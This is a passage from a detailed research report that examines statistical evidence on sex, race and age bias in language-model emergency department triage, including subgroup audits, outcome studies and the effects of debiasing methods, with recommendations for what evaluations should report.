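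These calculations also probably overstate the Hispanic–White difference. The Hispanic ratio was singled out because it was the highest of the four, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If the true ratio were 2.4, about 22,000 Hispanic pairs would be needed, even with every White stay included.

### Pulling small groups towards the average

Multilevel models correct for this tendency. They treat the subgroups as related and pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where the data are thinnest. On the logarithmic scale, the new estimate is

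w × (the group's own figure) + (1 − w) × (the overall figure), with w = τ²/(τ² + v)

Here v is the variance of the group's own estimate due to sampling, and τ² is how much the true figures vary between groups. Suppose the true ratios typically differ from the overall one by about 15%, which makes τ² about 0.02. The Hispanic estimate has a v of 0.047, so w = 0.02/0.067 = 0.30. The model would therefore give 30% of the weight to the Hispanic data and 70% to DeepSeek's overall ratio of 2.15:

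| Patients | Measured F/M ratio | Weight on the group's own data | Adjusted F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.14 | 73% | 2.14 |
| Black | 1.92 | 53% | 2.03 |
| Hispanic | 2.79 | 30% | 2.32 |
| Asian | 2.47 | 18% | 2.20 |

The value of τ² here is an assumption, but a multilevel model would normally estimate it from the spread of the groups. DeepSeek's four ratios are slightly closer together than sampling error alone would make them on average, so a standard estimate of τ² is zero, which would make all four adjusted ratios 2.15. With only four groups, the estimate of τ² is very uncertain.

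For combined groups such as older Asian women, the model usually starts with the result expected if the effects of sex, race and age simply added up. It then pulls each group's observed result towards that prediction. The remaining difference is the estimated interaction. This answers much of the objection to checking many subgroups, because a small group is less likely to show the largest difference through luck alone.

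The model also understates real outliers. For a group as small as the Asian patients, it would adjust a measured ratio of 4.0 to about 2.35, even if 4.0 were correct. A hospital deciding where to look more closely needs the measured ratio and the number of flips as well as the adjusted ratio.

Multilevel models can also go wrong when the data contain too little information to separate the effects being estimated. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed for differences between individual names in their hiring analysis. In one large batch of rankings, the model could not separate the variation it attributed to names from the effect of race, because each name belongs to only one racial group. The interval for the racial difference was five times as wide as in a sample a quarter of the size. They switched to a simpler method that didn't estimate a separate effect for each name.

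### Names, labels and other signals

A difference can be statistically reliable and still depend on how the audit signalled the patient's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, salary or legal advice. It measured how far each signal shifted a model's answers from those it gave with no signal. The shifts from different signals for the same racial group had an average correlation of 0.66, while the shifts from the same signal for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. Changing the type of signal therefore altered the pattern of answers more than changing the race did.

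Some of that may come from the format, because the names and labels appeared in a "memory" note above the question, and the note itself might shift the answers regardless of whom it described. But the gaps between Black and White users also varied by signal. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals produced more favourable answers for Black users and others for White users. The experiment didn't include Hispanic or Asian users.

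A model may take a Hispanic name as a sign of immigration status, so *AgentFairBench* does not interpret its results for those names as effects of race. EQUITRIAGE's Hispanic results also rely on names, so they too could reflect assumptions about immigration status.

Using several names per group keeps one odd name from looking like a racial difference. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, almost all of Gemma 3's apparent gap came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The gap was 0.07 points averaged over both names, but it would have been about 0.02 if Greg Baker had been one of ten White men's names and the other nine had produced results like the second name's. The comparison of signals supports using long lists. It used three sources of names, with 50 names for each combination of race and sex, and the shifts correlated at about 0.99 between sources, even though few names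 were on more than one list.

However, adding more names can't fix the problem if the model barely detects race from names. An audit that finds a difference using names should check whether the difference also appears when the text states the patient's race.

### How much do the two null audits rule out?

An audit that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected one large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by planting artificial disparities in their triage rankings. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so the method could miss an effect of that size.

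All 36 planned comparisons in the triage audit gave null results, but the evidence against a difference is much stronger for ratings than for rankings. When the models rated patients one at a time for priority, from 1 to 5, those with Black names averaged 0.003 points higher than those with White names, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.021. When the models ranked four patients against each other, the audit could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.23 positions.

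The rating result is strong for these five models and these cases. Recognition of the test probably doesn't explain it, because when the models were asked to describe the purpose of a request about a single applicant in their own words, they never called it a bias test. But all the triage results come from 12 invented patients, and the 1-to-5 rating is a general priority score rather than an ESI level. A set this small could easily miss a disparity confined to one complaint.

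The pain audit made 1,386 comparisons with the White man, and 25 had a p-value below 0.05. If no differences existed and the tests were exact, about 69 would fall below that threshold on average. The count can be lower than 69 because many tests used only six cases and could produce only a few p-values.

Whether any differences remained significant after correction depended on which comparisons counted as one family. Young and Matthews first made a family of the seven comparisons for each combination of model configuration, set of cases, way of signalling identity and outcome, and applied the Holm correction, a slightly less strict form of Bonferroni. Six differences, from three models, remained significant, and in all six the Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than the White man. The smallest uncorrected p-value was about 0.0007. When Young and Matthews treated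 all 1,386 comparisons as one family and used Benjamini–Hochberg, no differences remained significant.

Both answers are legitimate. A hospital considering DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, where Black men's pain ratings were about 0.15 points higher, should look at the seven comparisons for its own configuration. Anyone making a general claim about language models has to count all the places where a difference could appear. The six differences go in the same direction as the triage audits that changed the stated race, where the Black version of a case was usually rated more urgent. That agreement across different cases and models is a better reason to take the six differences seriously than their individual p-values.

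The audit rules out large differences in pain ratings but not in opioid treatment. On the 50 clinician-written cases, it could rule out differences in average ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale. For the share of patients offered an opioid, it could rule out only differences of more than about 16 percentage points. The smaller study, with six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations. More than half of the configurations tested on the clinician-written cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so in those configurations no other group could have received many more offers.

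## Do differences on written test cases mean harm to patients?

Differences on written test cases do not by themselves mean harm to patients. A lower urgency level harms a patient only if it is wrong for that patient, the nurse accepts it and the extra wait makes the illness worse. No audit that swaps sex or race has followed a case through all of those steps. The closest evidence is a study by Jarrett and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026), which used real patients and checked the models' choices against who later deteriorated. A history of frequent emergency visits or psychiatric emergencies sometimes led models to pass over the patient who got worse. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

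### From a lower level to a longer wait

Undertriage does delay care in some emergencies. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 adults at 21 community hospitals in northern California. All had one of three diagnoses: bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), a tear in the wall of the main artery (aortic dissection), or STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Undertriage here means a less urgent level than the patient's later treatment called for. The table shows typical times in minutes, adjusted for complaint, vital signs and other differences:

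| Condition | Step | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Head scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Bleeding around the brain | Blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Aortic dissection | Chest scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Aortic dissection | Beta blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Aortic dissection | Total stay in the department | 295 | 359 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the drug delays for the two conditions.)

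The extra 64 minutes for aortic dissection could lead to deaths. Sax and colleagues cite death rates of 0.5% to 2% per hour for tears close to the heart. If surgery started 64 minutes later, between one in 190 and one in 47 of those patients would die because of the delay. But the study didn't measure deaths, and patients with vaguer symptoms may be both more likely to be undertriaged and slower to diagnose.

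For STEMI, the triage level made less than a minute's difference. Nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol for rapid electrocardiograms, and doctors or nurses typically ordered one within five minutes whatever the level. DeepSeek's largest gap between women and men in EQUITRIAGE was for chest pain, so a protocol like this might prevent some of the harm. It wouldn't protect everyone with chest pain, because nearly half of the aortic dissection patients also arrived with it.

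Most patients who lose a level are in no such danger. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same hospitals, covered 5.3 million adult visits. Its published rates imply that about 3% of visits involved a critical intervention, such as a breathing tube or an intensive care admission. If DeepSeek's surplus of 44 flips per thousand pairs applied equally to those patients, a department with 50,000 visits by women a year would have about 70 critically ill women rated less urgent because of their sex. This is only a rough illustration, because EQUITRIAGE's sample was much sicker than a normal department's patients and a nurse could overrule the model.

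### What the nurse can see

A written case leaves out how the patient looks, which is valuable information. *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* (Iversen, Forberg and colleagues, 2015) compared two ratings of about 6,300 admissions to a Danish hospital. A trained nurse made one rating using the standard triage system. A phlebotomist, whose usual job is drawing blood, made the other after looking briefly at the patient and knowing only the main complaint. The phlebotomist's rating predicted death within 30 days better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62.

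Other studies suggest what staff can learn from such a glance. In *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations*, a medical student recorded features such as patients' breathing pattern, whether they could walk and whether they had brought a suitcase. These observations predicted the need for prompt attention and admission, but not death in hospital. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* found that a physician's first impression improved predictions of death for patients with nonspecific complaints, and suggested considering ESI 2 for those who look very ill.

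Without this information, a model has less evidence to use, so a word like "female" may influence its answer more than it would in a fuller description. If so, vignettes exaggerate the effect of the label. But a fuller description could also contain more signals of the patient's group, such as an accent, and nobody has compared vignettes with fuller descriptions.

A nurse who sees that a patient is grey and sweating will probably overrule an ESI 3. Borderline cases are harder to judge, and a small change in the text is most likely to change the level in those cases. The nurse also sees only one version of the patient, so she or he cannot check whether the level would differ for a patient of another race, gender or age. Alamoudi and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. Overrides also offer little protection where the nurse and the model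 share a bias.

### Errors in the nurses' own levels

Agreement with the nurse is also a poor test of safety. Sax and colleagues compared the nurses' levels in the 5.3 million visits with the care each patient turned out to need. By that standard, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of patients and undertriaged 3.3%. They gave ESI 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who had a critical intervention. Of those who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour, 46.8% had been rated ESI 2 and 14.1% ESI 3 or lower. A model that disagrees with the recorded level may therefore be right.

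Some of these errors look worse in hindsight than they were. Of the ESI 3 patients counted as undertriaged because they received one of the study's second-tier emergency drugs, nearly half were given concentrated glucose, and some of them may have had normal blood sugar when the nurse saw them.

The risk of undertriage also differed between groups. After adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk than White patients, while Hispanic and Asian patients had about the same risk as White patients. Women's risk was 19% lower than men's. Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. Multiplying the separate effects of race and sex gives about 46%, so the result doesn't suggest that being both Black and male raises risk beyond those separate effects.

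The lower figure for women doesn't prove that nurses recognise emergencies better in women. Only a patient who needs more care than expected can count as undertriaged, and the study compared undertriaged patients with all correctly triaged ones, most of whom were never critically ill. If men have more emergencies, they will have more undertriage even when nurses miss the same share in both sexes.

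### Pairs in which one patient got worse

Jarrett and colleagues used patients' later deterioration as the test, rather than nurses' triage levels. UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they paired emergency patients from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess who had similar severity on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open language models had to predict which patient would deteriorate and decide whom to prioritise. From the clinical information alone, all three picked the right patient at rates well above chance.

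The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who deteriorated and checked whether the model switched its choice to the other patient. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. The researchers also tested details such as substance use and age, but UT Southwestern Medical Center reports the strongest effects for frequent visits and psychiatric emergencies.

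Adding race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful shift. This fits the audit by Wang and colleagues, in which models usually rated the Black version of a case as slightly more urgent. A model with that tendency would rate a deteriorating patient as more urgent when the patient was described as Black, and this test would not count that as harm. As Alexander describes them, the tests added one detail at a time, so they can't show whether a psychiatric history lowers the urgency rating more for a Black woman than for a White man.

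Stigmatising descriptions caused more harmful switches than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This comparison is more convincing than the 9.4% and 9.5% figures because any change to the record could cause some switches, and both versions here contain added text. But the descriptions differed in medical content as well as tone. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, conclude from a separate experiment that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions.

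These results come closer to showing harm than a change in ESI level does, because the patient whom the model passed over did get worse. They still don't establish that the models were wrong to use the details. If frequent visitors deteriorated half as often as other patients with the same symptoms, a model that gave them lower priority would be right more often than wrong. Yet every switch it made in this test would count as harmful, because the test always added the detail to the record of the patient who deteriorated. That patient may never have been a frequent visitor in reality. Adding the same detail to the other patient's record would show how often it improves the choice, and the records of real frequent visitors would show how often they deteriorate.

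The percentages also come from difficult choices between patients. In a real waiting room, many pairs differ clearly in severity, so one extra detail would be less likely to change their order.

### Should sex or age ever change the level?

Lee and colleagues treat any change caused by sex or race as bias because the ESI guidelines contain no explicit rules for different demographic groups. They accept, however, that sex in particular may justify a different decision. Wong argues more specifically that triage systems must separate urgency from assumptions, based on sex and age, about a patient's most likely diagnosis.

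But some emergencies are more common in one sex. The two studies by Sax and colleagues cover the same hospitals and years, so dividing the diagnoses in one by the visits in the other gives approximate rates per 10,000 visits:

| Diagnosis | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| STEMI | 13.7 | 4.5 |
| Aortic dissection | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Bleeding around the brain | 1.5 | 1.9 |

STEMI patients were also older, with a median age of 64 compared with an average of 52 across all visits. A model that ignored sex and age would discard information about risk.

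A difference in probability doesn't automatically justify a difference in urgency, though. Suppose, using invented numbers for Wong's headache case, that ten young men and ten young women have a brain tumour that causes these symptoms. Another 40 men and 140 women have the same symptoms from something less dangerous. A tumour is then the cause for 20% of the men but under 7% of the women. A model that sent only the men to the emergency room would be following the probabilities, but it would miss ten of the 20 tumours.

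The dispute is therefore about how much risk is acceptable. If a 5% chance of a tumour requires an emergency visit, both the men and the women should go, but if the limit is 10%, only the men should. The limit for chest pain is low, since the ESI assigns level 2 to active pain that might be a heart attack. Even a threefold difference in risk would rarely justify ESI 3 for a woman and ESI 2 for a man with the same symptoms, though it might in milder cases close to the limit.

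Wong's proposal goes too far if it means ignoring probability altogether, because nearly any headache could be caused by a haemorrhage and a department can't treat every headache as urgent. A more workable version would base urgency on the probability of the dangerous diagnoses, even when a harmless diagnosis is more likely.

### A test based on outcomes

Patient outcomes can show whether a difference in how a model rates women and men is justified. Researchers would select the cases that the model rates ESI 3 when the patient is described as female and ESI 2 when the same patient is described as male, then look up what happened to the real patients. If the women needed urgent treatment much less often than the men, and no more often than other patients at ESI 3, the difference was justified. If the women needed it as often as the men, the lower urgency rating was unjustified. Repeating the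 check within each racial group or age band would show whether a difference justified for one group is also justified for another.

EQUITRIAGE's calibration result can't answer this question, because the two groups it compares seem to be largely the same patients. But Young and Matthews have the data for a first attempt. DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent in about 766 pairs. If roughly half of those patients were women, the sample would be large enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points in admission rates. The 91 of these pairs that involve chest pain, or the 81 that involve Hispanic patients, would be enough to detect only a difference of about 30 points. Many of DeepSeek's rating differences are also random, so the researchers would have to repeat each case and keep those in which the difference persists.

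Using admission as the outcome means relying on doctors' decisions, which may themselves be biased. Lifesaving treatment depends less on those decisions, but it is rare. If Asian women made up 2.4% of visits, as they do of eligible stays in the Boston database, 100,000 visits would include about 75 critically ill Asian women. That would be enough to estimate the share of them that a model identifies as critically ill to within about 11 percentage points either way.

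Past outcomes also reflect past triage. If a nurse rated a woman's case as less urgent than it was and the woman got worse while waiting, her record shows the effect of the delay as well as her original illness.

### What deployed tools have measured

The best-known recent deployment, studied by Taylor and colleagues, is a tool that shows triage nurses a recommended level, and it doesn't use a language model. *What if AI ran ER triage?* explains that the program works through a "tree" of possible decisions, and reports that patients spent less time in the emergency department with the tool in use and that nurses became more attentive to patients who needed hospital admission, surgery or intensive care.

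*AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025), a page promoting a webinar on the research, advertises better detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups", but gives no figures by group. The equity results appeared in a letter, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). Taylor is one of the letter's seven authors, and three others list an affiliation with the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter.

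The available figures are second-hand. AI CERTs' *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, a blog post that promotes the company's certification courses, reports that sensitivity for severe cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. If correct, this would be encouraging, because it concerns patients who were actually severely ill. But the post gives no starting rates, confidence intervals or false alarm rates, and a tool can raise sensitivity by rating more people as urgent. The post also doesn't split the gains by sex within each racial group.

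Even less evidence exists on triage outside hospitals. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of research up to November 2025, found four eligible studies of tools in real use. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%. None of the studies compared accuracy between sociodemographic groups, although the data to do so existed.

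*Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* summarises a more detailed evaluation by Colacci and colleagues (2025) of CHARTwatch, which uses conventional machine learning to predict death or transfer to intensive care among patients on hospital wards. CHARTwatch detected a similar share of deteriorating patients across age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood, but it gave more false alarms for the oldest patients. After its introduction, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, with no significant differences within subgroups.

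The share of homeless patients with new orders recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, the largest change for any one group. The rise came from what staff did after an alert, when a protocol prompted them to reassess high-risk patients. Colacci and colleagues lacked reliable data on race and used neighbourhood figures instead. They didn't analyse combined groups because too few patients had died or gone to intensive care.

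## Do corrections that work on average also work in each subgroup?

A correction can improve an overall figure while a subgroup's gap stays the same or grows, and almost nobody has checked whether this happens with language models. Of the remedies covered here for language-model triage, only step-by-step reasoning has published results for every combination of race and sex. The most direct test comes from conventional models that predict hospital admission.

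### Correcting for race and gender, separately or together

*Intersectional and marginal debiasing in prediction models for emergency admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) applied two kinds of correction to models that predict, soon after triage, whether the hospital will admit a patient. The models were logistic regressions and random forests, not language models. The data came from 160,016 visits in MIMIC-IV and 22,222 at Boston Children's Hospital. Marginal correction adjusts the model for women, for men and for each racial group, while intersectional correction adjusts it for each combination of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

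The two can differ because errors can cancel. The visits and actual admission rates below are from MIMIC-IV, but the predictions are invented:

| Patients | Visits | Admitted | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic women | 10,262 | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Hispanic men | 5,795 | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| White women | 50,174 | 36.2% | 35.6% |
| White men | 45,435 | 41.7% | 42.4% |

This model predicts 300 too many admissions for Hispanic women and White men, and 300 too few for Hispanic men and White women. These errors cancel in the totals for women, men, Hispanic patients and White patients, so marginal correction changes nothing and the prediction for Hispanic men stays 5 points too low.

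To correct calibration, the match between predicted and actual admission rates, Lett and colleagues used a procedure that finds a group whose predictions are off by more than a set limit, adjusts them, and repeats until no group exceeds the limit. It excludes groups below a chosen minimum share of patients. With a minimum of 10%, the highest they tried, Hispanic patients as a whole qualify, at 10.03% of visits, but Hispanic women (6.4%) and Hispanic men (3.6%) do not.

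With high minimums like this, the marginal and intersectional corrections gave similar results. When the settings included small groups, the intersectional correction mattered more for the combined groups. Their calibration error ranged from roughly 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and settings.

Small groups tended to have the largest errors and were the hardest to correct. MIMIC-IV has 257 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native women, and the researchers trained on half of the data. An admission rate based on about 128 visits has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a model forced to match it within a tenth of a point, the strictest limit they tried, is fitting noise. With very strict settings, the improvement in the training data only partly carried over to new patients.

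A separate procedure targeted false negatives, or admitted patients the model failed to flag. It gave some patients more weight in training based on their race and gender, and the intersectional version added weights for combinations of the two. In MIMIC-IV, false-negative rates in the combined groups were roughly 10% to 18%, depending on the model and correction. Overall accuracy barely changed, with an AUC of 0.84 or 0.85 for every correction, so AUC doesn't indicate whether a correction worked in the subgroups.

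### Telling the model to be fair

As the simplest remedy, Young and Matthews prompted their five language models to judge only clinical severity and ignore age, gender, race and name. They also tried a prompt that required step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the flip rate, then the surplus of flips against women per thousand pairs, calculated from the published ratios. A negative surplus means more flips against men.

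| Model | Standard prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% / 44 | 11.3% / 41 | 57.5% / 86 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% / 17 | 11.7% / 6 | 11.6% / 0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% / 5 | 38.1% / −42 | 46.9% / −35 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% / −5 | 34.3% / 8 | 46.9% / 9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% / −18 | 48.9% / −10 | 63.9% / −34 |

The fairness instruction helped Gemini, whose F/M ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy, though its flip rate stayed at 11.7%. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek, the model with the strongest bias against women. GPT-4.1-Nano had treated men and women nearly equally, but with the instruction it became about as biased against men as DeepSeek is against women.

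Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction draws the model's attention to the details it is supposed to ignore. Some of the extra flips in GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could also be noise, because nobody measured how often these models change their answers to identical text under this prompt. But GPT-4.1-Nano's new lean against men is real, because it is more than six standard deviations from zero.

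Results by race and age are available only for the standard prompt, so it is unclear which patients benefited from Gemini's improvement. Under that prompt, Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those 65 and over. If the instruction reduced the surplus by the same amount per thousand pairs at every age, the overall ratio would be 1.10, as observed, but the ratio would be about 0.8 for the youngest patients and about 1.7 for the oldest. Older women would still be at a clear disadvantage, and young men's disadvantage would have grown.

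Wang and colleagues studied teams of five copies of a model, with a final step that combines the copies' answers. Adding a fairness instruction to that step changed the gap between the Black and White versions by at most about 0.02 ESI levels, in no consistent direction. Removing race from the text at that step worked no better, because the copies' answers already differed by race. The researchers did not publish either result by sex within each racial group.

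### Why two audits disagree about step-by-step reasoning

Lee and colleagues found smaller differences by sex and race when models reasoned step by step, but in EQUITRIAGE flip rates rose sharply with step-by-step reasoning in four of the five models.

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. A flip rate counts every changed answer, including random ones, and a long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to reach a different answer. Lee and colleagues compared average levels, in which random changes mostly cancel. But random changes can't explain everything, because DeepSeek's surplus of flips against women nearly doubled, from 44 to 86 per thousand. Flips in both directions became much more common, so its F/M ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, which would look like an improvement in an audit that reported only the ratio.

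The audits also had no models in common and used different prompts. Young and Matthews told the models to work through the complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources before choosing a level. They think that listing risk factors one by one led the models to treat each as a reason for more urgency. Under this prompt, Gemini assigned ESI 1 in 93% of cases. Its ratio of exactly 1.00 therefore doesn't show that it was fair, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same level can hardly favour anyone.

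Gemini's collapse may have a more mundane cause. The researchers capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words). If the reasoning ran past the cap, the software that extracted the ESI level may have taken a number from the middle of the text. Reading a few dozen of the answers would show whether this happened.

In the audits, step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy on Boston hospital records. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the triage levels nurses assigned, fell from 0.562 to 0.386 in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, and from 0.535 to 0.359 for DeepSeek in EQUITRIAGE. Kappa fell much less on the other cases in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, from 0.599 to 0.598 on Korean hospital records and from 0.923 to 0.909 on cases from the ESI handbook.

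Lee and colleagues published average levels for all twelve combinations of race and sex, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for four models. These are the best evidence on how any of these remedies affects combined groups. But some of the averages under the standard prompt seem to leave out most of the patients. If the averages under the two prompts cover different patients, a smaller gap under one prompt might not mean less bias.

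### Removing the patient's details

EQUITRIAGE's "blind" cases remove name, age and gender, which makes the two versions of each pair identical, so a counterfactual test cannot detect bias. A model could still treat real women and men differently if other details in their records differ.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such details, including insurance, housing and previous emergency visits. GPT-4o-mini rated 220 Boston visits three times for each detail: as recorded, with a favourable sentence added, and with an unfavourable one added. For three-quarters of the details, the two sentences led to significantly different average ESI levels. For some details, both sentences moved the rating in the same direction.

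Ambulance arrival can stand in for race. The model rated patients as more urgent when they came by ambulance, and in the Boston data White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients at the same ESI level. To use invented numbers, if an ambulance raised urgency by 0.2 levels and White patients were 10 percentage points more likely to use one, the average gap would be 0.02 levels, which is as large as some of the gaps that the race label itself produced in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

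The sentences about transport also differed in whether the patient was delayed, though. One patient came by ambulance after delays in finding a ride, and the other came by car after "recognizing his symptoms promptly", with "his" used even for women. A delay could reasonably make a patient's case more urgent. Zhang also left race and gender in every prompt, so the study doesn't show what happens when a hospital removes them, although Young and Matthews cite it as if it did. Zhang reports no results for subgroups.

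Young and Matthews conclude that age accounts for the bias that remains in DeepSeek after blinding. That conclusion doesn't follow from DeepSeek's F/M ratios of 1.25 with age kept and 1.00 with age removed, because only the 1.25 ratio compares unlabelled cases with their labelled originals.

Removing the labels could alone produce the ratio of 1.25. Changing a woman's labels to a man's gave a surplus of 44 flips per thousand. If the model treats an unlabelled patient as somewhere between a woman and a man, deleting the labels should have about half that effect, or 22 per thousand. The ratio of 1.25 corresponds to about 14 per thousand, so age need not contribute. A better test would delete the age from both versions and keep the names and genders. If DeepSeek's ratio then fell well below 2.15, age would be part of the cause.

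Blinding also reduces accuracy. Removing all three details lowered kappa from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini and from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek. Most of that loss could be among older patients, since the same chest pain is more worrying at 80 than at 20. Young and Matthews published these figures only for all patients together.

### Training on triage cases

Aljohani and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 117,000 case descriptions with nurses' ESI levels, plus 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook. When they added single lines of background to 352 children's cases, the original model changed its answer 16.0% of the time and the fine-tuned one 5.3%. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, changed its answer 40.8% of the time.

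A model could achieve a low rate by ignoring every added line, so the researchers ran a positive control, adding findings that should make a case more urgent. The table shows how often each model responded with a more urgent level:

| Added finding | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Active seizure | 85.8% | 100% |
| New confusion | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| Severe pain | 63.9% | 89.8% |
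| Will probably need several tests and treatments | 35.8% | 39.5% |

The fine-tuned model therefore responded more to clinical findings and less to background details. It also kept its answer in about 96% of tests on 245 handbook cases, which Aljohani and colleagues describe as external. The training set also contained 245 handbook-style cases, so the two sets may overlap.

Fine-tuning improved the average, but not the results for every kind of background. When a line said that the child arrived during a busy night or weekend, the original model lowered the urgency in 25 cases and the fine-tuned model in 37. For a psychiatric history, the number rose from 6 to 12. These counts are small, but they show that a lower overall rate can hide increases for particular backgrounds.

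Less urgent answers became rarer for every race label. But Aljohani and colleagues added only one detail at a time and did not vary sex, so they have no results for combined groups.

### A team that sees different versions of the patient

Wang and colleagues gave each of the five copies in a team a different version of the same patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. The copies then discussed the case as usual, and the researchers compared the final answers of the copies given the Black and White versions. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap was 67% to 94% smaller than in ordinary teams' decisions. When each copy read only the one before it in a chain, the gap widened in three of the five models. For Mistral, it grew from 0.053 to 0.138 levels.

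These figures measure disagreement within the team, not unequal decisions. The mixed team makes one decision per patient, and its final step uses a text without race, so the patient's race label cannot change the result. Giving all five copies the unlabelled text is a simpler way to achieve this. It was also about as accurate. On the 60 cases with a recorded ESI level, Qwen3's average error was 0.79 levels with the mixed team and 0.80 with the unlabelled text.

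Wang and colleagues argue that a mixed team would still be useful when the text hints at race without stating it. They did not test this, and it's hard to see how anyone could write White and Black versions of a medication list.

Combining different models may help too. A team with one copy of each of the five models still favoured the Black version, but by only 0.017 levels, and it had the lowest average error of any team in the study (0.71). That result comes from three runs on the same 120 cases.

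None of these team results covers race and sex together. Every copy in the mixed team still saw the patient's recorded sex, so the team could rate a Hispanic woman as less urgent than a Hispanic man with the same symptoms. Covering every combination of four races and two sexes would take eight copies. Deleting the sex as well would take less computation, but the model would lose information that matters for some complaints.

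## What should an evaluation of a triage model report, and what do the rules require?

An evaluation should report undertriage and overtriage for combinations of race, sex and age that the evaluators chose before the test, with the number of patients behind every figure. None of the audits covered here reports triage results for all three attributes together. The US and EU rules described below don't explicitly require such results. The US requirement to tell hospitals how fair a predictive tool is ends on 28 December 2026.

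### Eight things to report

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Subgroups named before the test | Otherwise the evaluators can choose the groups that make the model look best or worst. |
| Patients or pairs in each cell, and flips in each direction | Readers can then calculate intervals themselves and add up the cells of several audits. |
| Undertriage and overtriage separately, with the reference stated | A model that rates ten patients one level too low and ten others one level too high has an average error of zero. |
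| A 95% interval for every figure | A ratio of 2.0 can come from 15 flips or from 1,500. |
| The noise floor, measured on the same cases through the same service | A flip rate of 12% means little if the model also changes 12% of its answers to identical text. |
| A test of interaction | A gap can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both. |
| Results by complaint | DeepSeek-V3.1's F/M ratio was 2.15 overall and 9.10 for chest pain. |
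| A test of the whole system as deployed | The prompt, the hosting service and the nurse can each change the level a patient ends up with. |

Evaluators should also decide in advance what result would count as a failure, and their thresholds should cover every possible value. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews called a demographic parity difference below 0.05 acceptable, one between 0.05 and 0.10 concerning, and one above 0.20 unacceptable, but they gave no label to differences between 0.10 and 0.20.

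The last item in the table needs the most work, because a hospital's triage system includes not only the model but also a particular prompt, surrounding software and a nurse who can overrule it. If the software combines answers from several copies of a model, as in the audit by Wang and colleagues, testing one copy isn't enough.

Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every ESI 1 or 2 rating that a model assigns. This would catch overtriage, but if the model wrongly rated a woman with chest pain ESI 3, her rating would not be checked. To catch undertriage, clinicians would also have to confirm ESI 3 ratings, at least for the most dangerous complaints.

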